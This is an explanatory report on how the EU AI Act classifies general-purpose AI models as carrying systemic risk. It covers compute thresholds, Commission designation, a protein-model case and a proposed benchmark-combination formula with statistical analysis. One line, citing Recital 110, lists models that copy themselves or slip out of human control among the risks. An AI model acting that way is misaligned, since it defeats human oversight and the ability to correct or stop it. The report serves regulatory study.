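# Benchmarks as regulatory thresholds for high-impact AI capabilities and systemic risk

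## What is an AI benchmark, and why do laws now refer to them?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release models, and customers and journalists use the scores as a rough guide to which model is ahead. Since 2024, these scores may also have legal consequences. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models have "high-impact capabilities". Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, bases the evaluation of those capabilities on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

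The only number in the article is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The article names no benchmark and gives no score. Which tests should count alongside compute, and what result on them should trigger the duties, is still undecided.

### The parts of a benchmark

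*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides a benchmark into a task, a test dataset and a metric. The task is the problem the model has to solve, stated as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The test dataset is a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. It has to stay separate from the training data, since a model that has already seen the answers may only be recalling them. The metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a measure of success, usually a single number called the score.

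A hypothetical benchmark has 200 multiple-choice science questions. One asks for the pressure of nitrogen in a sealed, rigid flask at 450 kelvin, given that it is 1 atmosphere at 300 kelvin. The options are (A) 0.67, (B) 1, (C) 1.5 and (D) 2.25 atmospheres. At constant volume, pressure is proportional to absolute temperature, so the correct answer is C. The testers send the question to the model, a program extracts the letter from the reply, and the model earns 1 point for C and 0 for anything else. A model that earns 164 points in total scores 164/200, or 82%. Random guessing would average 25%.

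Even a test this simple can be scored in different ways. A reply of "1.5 atmospheres" with no letter is correct, but a strict program gives it 0. The number of attempts matters more. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a second model might get each question right 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. With one attempt per question, its expected score is 70%. If a question counts as solved when any of five attempts is right, the expected score is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. If all five attempts must be right, it is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The model and the questions are the same in all three cases, so a law that named a benchmark without specifying the metric would leave it unclear which of these scores counts.

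### Other kinds of test

The flask question belongs to a capability benchmark, which measures how well a model performs tasks. A safety benchmark measures harmful outputs, harmful tendencies or resistance to misuse. A safety benchmark item, also invented, might be a request for a message that tricks a pensioner into revealing a bank password. The model's score is the share of such requests it declines.

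A model's safety and capability scores can differ on the same subject. A model that knows a great deal about dangerous pathogens but refuses every question about them would have a high safety score, while its capability score would depend on whether the testers could get around the refusals. Classification under Article 51 depends on what a model can do, so the capability score is the one that matters.

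Safety benchmarks are also newer. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey by Röttger and colleagues in which roughly 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and as many as 15 new datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. Many of these benchmarks were less than two years old when the Act became law.

Red-teaming works differently from both. Testers try to make the model misbehave and change their approach as they see its replies. Eriksson and colleagues distinguish this from a quantitative benchmark, where people fix the tasks, data and metrics beforehand and the test then runs without them. Because red-teamers take part throughout, they can find failures that nobody had thought to list. The result also depends on the team, so a report of "no serious failures found" partly reflects the testers' skill and patience.

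An uplift study measures people as well as the model. Researchers give one group of participants access to the model and another group ordinary resources such as a search engine. They set both groups a task that stands in for a step towards causing harm, then compare the results. In an invented example, if 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 35 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This method comes closest to measuring what a regulator worries about, which is whether the model makes harm easier. But it is slow, and each new model needs a new round of participants.

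### What the legal terms mean

The Act's chapter on models covers general-purpose AI models. These can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. The definition in Article 3 excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the French company Mistral's models as examples of general-purpose models.

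High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition sets no fixed level of skill, so on a plain reading the threshold rises whenever a better model appears. In this it differs from the original benchmark in land surveying, which was a groove cut into a surface as a reference point for measuring heights. The word "recorded" also implies that somebody has measured the leading models in a comparable way, but the definition does not specify who does this or how.

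Systemic risk is a large-scale risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread across the value chain, that is, from one model into the many products that companies build on it. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples:

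- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- models that copy themselves or slip out of human control
- disinformation that threatens democratic values
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city

According to the same recital, the risk also depends on factors other than a model's capabilities, including the tools it can use, how its provider releases it and how easily someone can remove its guardrails.

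Under Article 51, however, a model with high-impact capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk, and the Commission does not first have to show that it is dangerous. The legislators reasoned in Recital 111 that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Act therefore uses measurements of capability in place of measurements of risk, which is a demanding use for a benchmark made up of science questions.

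### What classification costs a provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also notify the Commission and meet the further duties of Article 55.

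The first of these is to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

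Benchmarks can thus be used twice, first to decide whether these duties apply and then in the evaluation that the duties require. There are no official standards for that evaluation. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament timeline. It instead points providers to the Code of Practice, which they can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties.

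Classification gives a provider more duties that it can be fined for breaching, though a high score does not itself incur a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The European Commission can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

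### From publication to enforcement

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. The Council and the Parliament, which together pass EU laws, added the chapter on general-purpose models. The final Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The chapter on penalties has applied since the same day, except for Article 101, which provides for fines on providers of general-purpose models. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the current wording. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the special rules for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

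The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Acting through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, it can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks and impose fines. In the preceding year, the Office had relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it still describes as its first tool of choice. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers.

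The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It left Articles 51 to 55 and the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The Act classifies a system as "high-risk" because of its use, while "systemic risk" refers to a model's capabilities.

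### Why legislators want a number

Legislators wanted a measurable general rule, but they left some cases to expert judgement by allowing the Commission to designate individual models by decision. In Recital 111 they described training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and called for benchmarks and indicators to supplement it, on the condition that these be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

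Benchmarks are attractive partly because they can be cheap to run. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers commonly see them as cheap and quick enough to use throughout a model's development. Once the questions exist, testing another model takes mostly computing time, though that can be expensive. Their review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to reach a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. The cost of a regulatory test would depend heavily on how much effort the rules require the tester to put into getting the model's best performance.

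Numerical scores also allow comparison between models, which is almost unavoidable because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to other models. It is easier to rank two models that took the same 200 questions under the same metric than to rank two red-team reports by different teams, which takes a long argument. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to condense the results of many existing benchmarks into a compact measure of capability and use it to identify models with high-impact capabilities.

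Regulators can also check a benchmark score. If a provider reports 82%, the AI Office can run the same questions under the same settings and compare the results, provided it has access to the model, which it can now request. A provider can run the same test in advance to find out whether it should expect the extra duties.

Researchers built these tests for a purpose other than regulation. Eriksson and colleagues adopt a definition from Raji and colleagues, in which a benchmark is typically "a shared framework for comparing AI models". Approximate scores are often good enough for comparing models, but they are much less suitable for deciding where a legal duty begins.

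Suppose a law set a threshold of 80% on the invented science test. The model that scored 82% would exceed it by four questions. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all the questions the testers might have asked, the standard error of the score is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points, and the model's underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 87%. A researcher comparing this model with one that scored 79% could call the result a near tie and run a longer test, but the provider would have to meet the duties of Article 55 and so would have a strong reason to dispute individual questions.

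A longer test would shrink that error, but it would not show that science questions help measure systemic risk. The Commission's own Joint Research Centre warns in *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary of the review by Eriksson and colleagues, that many benchmarks fail to measure what their makers claim and that some lack a clear definition of what they are meant to assess. The Centre concludes that policymakers will have to help work out which benchmarks deserve trust. Under Article 51, much of that work falls to the Commission, which must supplement the benchmarks and indicators where necessary as the technology changes.

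## When does the EU AI Act treat a model as carrying systemic risk?

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to rebut that presumption. These rules do not cover models that are not general-purpose, however dangerous they may be.

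### High-impact capabilities

Article 51(1)(a) depends on what a model can do, whatever its training compute. If a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute threshold, matched the leading models, it would have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would not need to make a decision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the extra duties begin as soon as a model meets the condition, and that the required level of capability moves with the leading models.

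It is hard to know when a model has reached that level because the Act names no tests, so a provider cannot look up the score that would match the leading models. The notification rule does not resolve this. The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or once it becomes known that it will. But in a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission recognises only the compute threshold and a sufficiently large modification of an existing high-impact model as triggers for this duty until it adopts further rules.

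In the Commission's view, a benchmark score therefore does not trigger the obligation to report a model, so the provider of the model trained with 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations would not have to report it. On a literal reading of the Act, that provider could still owe the Article 55 duties.

### Designation by the Commission

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate an individual model. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces:

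- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools
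- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Benchmarks are one of seven criteria in the annex, which does not weight them. The only number it sets is 10,000 business users, which establishes a model's reach but does not by itself require designation. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. The Commission may rely on equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities, so a model with middling test scores could in principle qualify because very many businesses depend on it. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

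A provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it that its model has been designated. If a provider should have notified the Commission about a model but didn't, the Commission can still designate it. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the provider may face a fine.

### The compute presumption

According to Recital 111, the 10^25 figure includes the computation used for all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

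Providers plan this computation in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate it before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification should give the estimate to two significant digits, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider calculated it.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute, because the Commission treats the provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and later decides to use another 3 × 10^24 to improve the model's reasoning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week notification period starts when the company knows that it will pass the threshold.

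Compute is a disputed measure of capability, but a provider can estimate it before training a model, when it cannot yet run benchmarks.

### How a provider can argue against classification

A provider whose model passes the compute threshold may contest the classification. Article 52(2) requires the provider to submit its arguments with the notification and treats successful challenges as exceptional. The Commission considers that the provider bears the burden of proof.

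A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission says that providers should include whatever information they have about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. It accepts forecasts as well as actual scores because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Developers can make a forecast through a scaling analysis, in which they test smaller versions of a model and extend the trend to the planned size.

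For example, a provider might plan to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its smaller versions, trained with 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, score 41%, 48% and 55% on some benchmark. Each doubling of compute has added 7 points, so the full model should score about 62%. If the leading models score 90%, the provider has a reasonable case. The provider has an incentive to pick a benchmark on which its model does badly, and its case would be weaker if it had done so. The Commission has not said which benchmarks it prefers for this purpose, or how far behind the leaders a model has to be.

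The Commission strongly advises providers to add other information that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, expected use of tools, and context length (how much material it can handle at once). It will also consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is presumably easier to argue for than one trained with 8 × 10^25. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

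A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the argument that safeguards keep the risk under control. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards help the provider meet its Article 55 duties. A highly capable model would therefore still be classed as posing systemic risk even if it refused every dangerous request. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

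Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the provider see a draft decision and respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

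### When a classification can end

The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. One such reason might be that newer models have overtaken the designated model on the benchmarks the Commission relied on. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

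Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the category through the compute presumption. The provider can present arguments with its notification, but the model's training compute does not fall as the model ages. The model may therefore remain in the category long after others have surpassed it, even though the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models.

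Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information.

### Has the Commission added any benchmarks?

Article 51(3) tasks the Commission with keeping these rules current through delegated acts, which let it amend or add non-essential parts of a law. The Commission "shall" adopt them to change the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, but only "when necessary", and the article sets no deadline. The word "supplement" is slightly odd, since there is no existing list of benchmarks.

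Under Recital 111, any new benchmark, like the compute threshold, should be a strong predictor of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This is a demanding standard for one test, because a mathematics benchmark might predict how well a model does on other reasoning tasks but be a poor guide to whether it could help someone build a weapon. The recital does not specify how strong a prediction has to be or how anyone should demonstrate it. It also allows the measures to reflect how a provider will release a model and how many users it may affect, which no capability test can show.

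As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used the power in Article 51(3). Its consolidated text of 27 July 2026 contains the original 10^25 compute threshold and no named benchmark, and the European Parliament's October timeline lists no delegated act on classification. The Commission does, though, describe the compute threshold as "currently under review" on an undated page.

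The Commission seems to be giving benchmarks lower priority than the compute threshold. In February 2026 the news service MLex saw an internal Commission note on secondary legislation for the Act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether the criteria could still be adopted in 2026.

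There is also no public record of a designation under Article 51(1)(b). The AI Office evidently regards some models as carrying systemic risk, because it sent their providers additional questions in August 2026, as Mätzler reports. But a model can enter the category through the compute presumption without a designation. On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. That decision has no bearing on Article 51, because the Digital Services Act is a separate EU law on online platforms and search engines.

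### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

On the Commission's reading, a model that matches the leading models is classified as carrying systemic risk unless its provider can prove an exception. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) disagree in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, and that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they reason, any leading model would count as systemically risky, even if near-perfect guardrails meant it posed no such risk.

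The Act's wording mostly favours the Commission. Under Article 51(1), a model "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk if it meets any of the conditions, and Recital 111 says that a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present systemic risks. Article 52(2) partly supports the other side, because it allows for a model that has the capabilities without the risk, so the legislators saw the two as separable. But it also requires the provider to prove that the risk is absent, which would make little sense if the Commission had to prove the risk first.

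The guardrails example conflicts directly with the Commission's position on safeguards, but that position is not final. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the guidelines are not legally binding, although they will guide enforcement. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

If a model's capabilities are enough for it to count as carrying systemic risk, a regulator could classify it on benchmark scores alone. If Hacker and colleagues are right, the regulator would also need evidence of a significant risk that is specific to advanced models.

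The meaning of "specific" is not obvious here. If a type of risk had to be absent from weaker models, very little would qualify, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk only had to come from abilities that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text, large-scale discrimination or false statements by ordinary chatbots could qualify too. Hacker and colleagues prefer this broad meaning but conclude that the Act supports a narrower one, under which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

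Suppose attackers succeed in 5% of attempts with an older model and 20% with a new one. Under the narrower meaning, the risk is specific to the new model. If the rates were 30% and 31%, the risk would not be specific to the new model, even though more attacks would succeed than in the first example.

Hacker and colleagues see a defect in the law because it defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. A model could drop out of the category because a better one had appeared, while remaining just as dangerous and just as widely used. (The compute presumption may limit this in practice, since it does not lapse.) It also becomes unclear which models are the "most advanced" when progress stalls. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk without reference to how advanced a model is, and then state separately which models owe the Article 55 duties. The criteria for those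 duties could include a minimum benchmark score, training compute, release date or company size.

The Digital Services Act already works somewhat like this. Its systemic-risk duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a platform remains covered even if a rival has better technology.

### Could the Commission designate a protein model?

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords describing its function, and the model predicts what is missing, which lets the user design new proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's provider should be required to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but conclude that the Act does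 not currently cover the model in a meaningful way.

Qureshi and colleagues, who are concerned about biological weapons, divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. Modest help at several steps can make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each of seven independent steps had a 50% chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising four of those chances to 60% would roughly double that, to 1.6%. These percentages are only an illustration, and Qureshi and colleagues measured no such effect. They describe their ratings as subjective and cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk.

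Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training compute at about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, so they look to designation under Article 51(1)(b). Annex XIII partly supports this route. It names biological sequences, and its reference to thresholds for each type of input and output suggests that the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models. A comparison with chatbots would be useless, because ESM3 does not accept questions in human language and so could not be tested on an ordinary science benchmark.

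Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, so ESM3 would first have to meet the definition in Article 3(63). That definition requires a model to show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into many other systems. The annex's mention of biological sequences might refer to language models that can also process them.

Other software can clearly use ESM3's outputs. Recital 98 also supports classing ESM3 as general, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The case is weaker on the range of tasks. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, label functions and refine designs, but all of these tasks concern proteins. The Act does not specify whether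 a variety of tasks within one field is enough.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. Its examples of models that exceed the compute threshold but fall outside the definition include ones trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to play chess or to model weather patterns or physical systems.

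Qureshi and colleagues find no clear way around this criterion, but paragraph 20 of the Commission's guidelines contains a narrow exception. A model that fails the criterion may still be general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's examples make this exception hard to claim for a protein model. In a footnote, the Commission also leaves open the possibility of using benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. The designers of such a benchmark would have to decide whether to count ten protein tasks as ten tasks or as one.

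Another problem is that the 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP that Qureshi and colleagues attribute to the smallest version probably belongs to the largest. The smallest version was trained on 771 billion tokens (the small units into which a model's data is divided). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through the data. The smallest version would have needed about 165 passes to reach the published figure. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed a little over two.

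This weakens the argument, which focuses on the small version because anyone can download it. On this estimate, the small version probably meets neither the Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion nor its language criterion. The large version meets the compute criterion, but users can access it only through EvolutionaryScale's own interface, which has safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. The quickest would be for the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising the guidelines to cover models that are general within a specialised field. The EU could also use other instruments, such as export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act. The most robust remedy within the AI Act would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not,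 but this would take a long legislative process.

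## How could benchmark scores be turned into a legal threshold?

A regulator could combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and set the threshold at the number an existing model achieves. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) works out this idea for the EU AI Act. It gives criteria for choosing benchmarks, a set of six, instructions for running them, a formula for combining the scores, and an example with 33 models.

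The Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025 in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study came from a pool of 15 outside experts who gave the Centre technical input on the Act. The proposal is not Commission policy, and it covers only high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method would be a suitable legal tool for deciding which models carry systemic risk.

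### Choosing and running the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest five criteria for a benchmark:

- Researchers and companies generally accept it. Signs of this include more than 100 citations, or regular use in companies' own comparisons of leading models.
- It measures general capabilities, or adds a skill that the rest of the basket misses.
- It is not saturated, meaning that the three most capable models are not all within 1 percentage point of the maximum.
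- Its questions are public, so that providers can test their own models.
- It is affordable. A run should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

They admit that indicators such as citation counts are arbitrary and easy to cherry-pick, so they would leave the final decision to the body that selects the benchmarks, perhaps with advice from a multidisciplinary expert group. They suggest a basket of four question-and-answer tests and two agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a longer task with software tools.

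| Benchmark | What the model does | How much of it to run |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answers multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with ten options | All of it, once |
| GPQA-diamond | Answers 198 science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes each | All of it, three times |
| MATH level 5 | Solves the hardest problems in a five-level mathematics benchmark | All of it, three times |
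| HumanEval | Writes 164 short computer programs | All of it, three times |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 50 of 500 tasks |
| MLE-bench | Does machine-learning engineering | The "lite" subset |

In the question-and-answer tests, the model reasons step by step and sees no worked examples. Its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is 1. When a test is run three times, the result is the average. For the agent benchmarks, the model gets a command line, the programming language Python and a code-editing tool. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not ask for the best possible setup, because they "merely need to find relative capability differences".

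### How component analysis works

A regulator then needs a way to combine several scores into one. Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many related measurements with a few. The method starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

With only two benchmarks, each model would be a dot on a graph. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a single number that preserves as much as possible of the differences between models. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures remaining differences, such as a model being better at coding than its overall level suggests.

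Scores on some tests are more spread out than on others, so the analyst first standardises them by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose test A has an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points, while test B has an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points. A model that scores 80% on A and 55% on B is one standard deviation above average on both. For two positively correlated tests, the first component always gives each a weight of about 0.707, so this model's position is 0.707 + 0.707, or about 1.41. A model that scores 80% on A but only 25% on B has a position of 0, the same as an average model, because its above-average score on A cancels its below-average score on B.

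The method is only useful if scores on the tests are closely correlated. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the first component accounts for (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of the variance in the standardised scores. For the four question-and-answer tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the first three components accounted for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.6 between the tests. They interpret the first component as general capability.

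The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a larger dataset. Its Epoch Capabilities Index condenses 39 benchmarks into one number. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the underlying data accounts for about half the variance. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that rank high on it tend to be good at agent tasks but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the top five models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

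Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. Models might have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or companies might work separately on many abilities and improve all of them for each release. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the question as open. If models have one underlying ability, a regulator can use tests of science, mathematics and coding to learn something about skills that nobody tested. If companies improve each ability separately, a model could be far ahead in an area that the basket leaves out.

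### The formula

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four question-and-answer tests on 33 models and obtained this formula, in which M, G, L and H are a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, as fractions between 0 and 1:

**Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25**

The constant sets the average model's score at 0. After standardisation the four tests have almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because the models' scores varied least on it, so a one-percentage-point gain there is more unusual.

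For illustration, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. It scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests. Mistral Large scored 69.7%, 41.9%, 55.6% and 86.6%. The formula gives:

- GPT-4o: 2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98
- Mistral Large: 2.60 × 0.697 + 3.27 × 0.419 + 2.30 × 0.556 + 1.98 × 0.866 − 5.25 ≈ 0.93

The study reports slightly higher figures, 0.993 and 0.942, because they come from unrounded coefficients. With GPT-4o's 0.99 as the threshold, nine of the 33 models would have high-impact capabilities, while Mistral Large, in tenth place, would not. DeepSeek-V3, at 1.83, would qualify and Llama 3.1 405B, at 0.52, would not, although DeepSeek used far less training compute than Meta.

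Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that takes a plain average of the four scores. On their data, this selects the same nine models. GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%. The regulator could instead choose the weights, and with models this close, its choice could decide the outcome. If mathematics counted for 40% and the other tests for 20% each, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o by 61.9% to 60.6%.

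### A difference of four questions

The published scores of GPT-4o and Mistral Large differ by 0.051. Each question on GPQA-diamond is worth 3.27/198, or about 0.0165. Mistral Large would have crossed the threshold with four more correct answers, while three would have left it just below.

Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The standard error of Mistral Large's score on the 198 questions, calculated as for the invented science test, is √(0.419 × 0.581 / 198), or 3.5 percentage points, which is about seven questions. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about ten questions.

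Testing both models on the same questions reduces this error, because both tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 97 questions, which gives the standard error of ten (√97). If GPT-4o and Mistral Large disagreed on only 40, the standard error would be √40, or about six questions, which is still more than four. The published table does not show how often they disagreed.

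Averaging three runs, as the protocol requires, reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions. A legislator could treat the threshold as a score on these 198 questions, like the pass mark of an exam. The choice of questions would then cause no statistical error, but the law would classify models by their answers to those questions, while the Act's definition refers to capabilities.

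A regulator could instead treat the threshold as a band and look more closely at any model inside it. The standard error of one model's combined score on all four tests is about 0.13, mostly because GPQA-diamond and HumanEval have few questions. A band extending two standard errors on either side of GPT-4o's score would include four other models: Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro.

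### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by disturbing the data and measuring how much the ranking changed. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. It is 1 if all pairs stay in the same order and −1 if they all reverse. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.966 means nine pairs reversed.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped |
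|---|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.966 | 9 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

(The study reports two values for the 10-point noise, 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only 0.8182 corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs, so 0.7208 is probably left over from an earlier draft.) Removing models at random also changed the ranking little. The average tau was still 0.813 with 30 of the 33 models removed.

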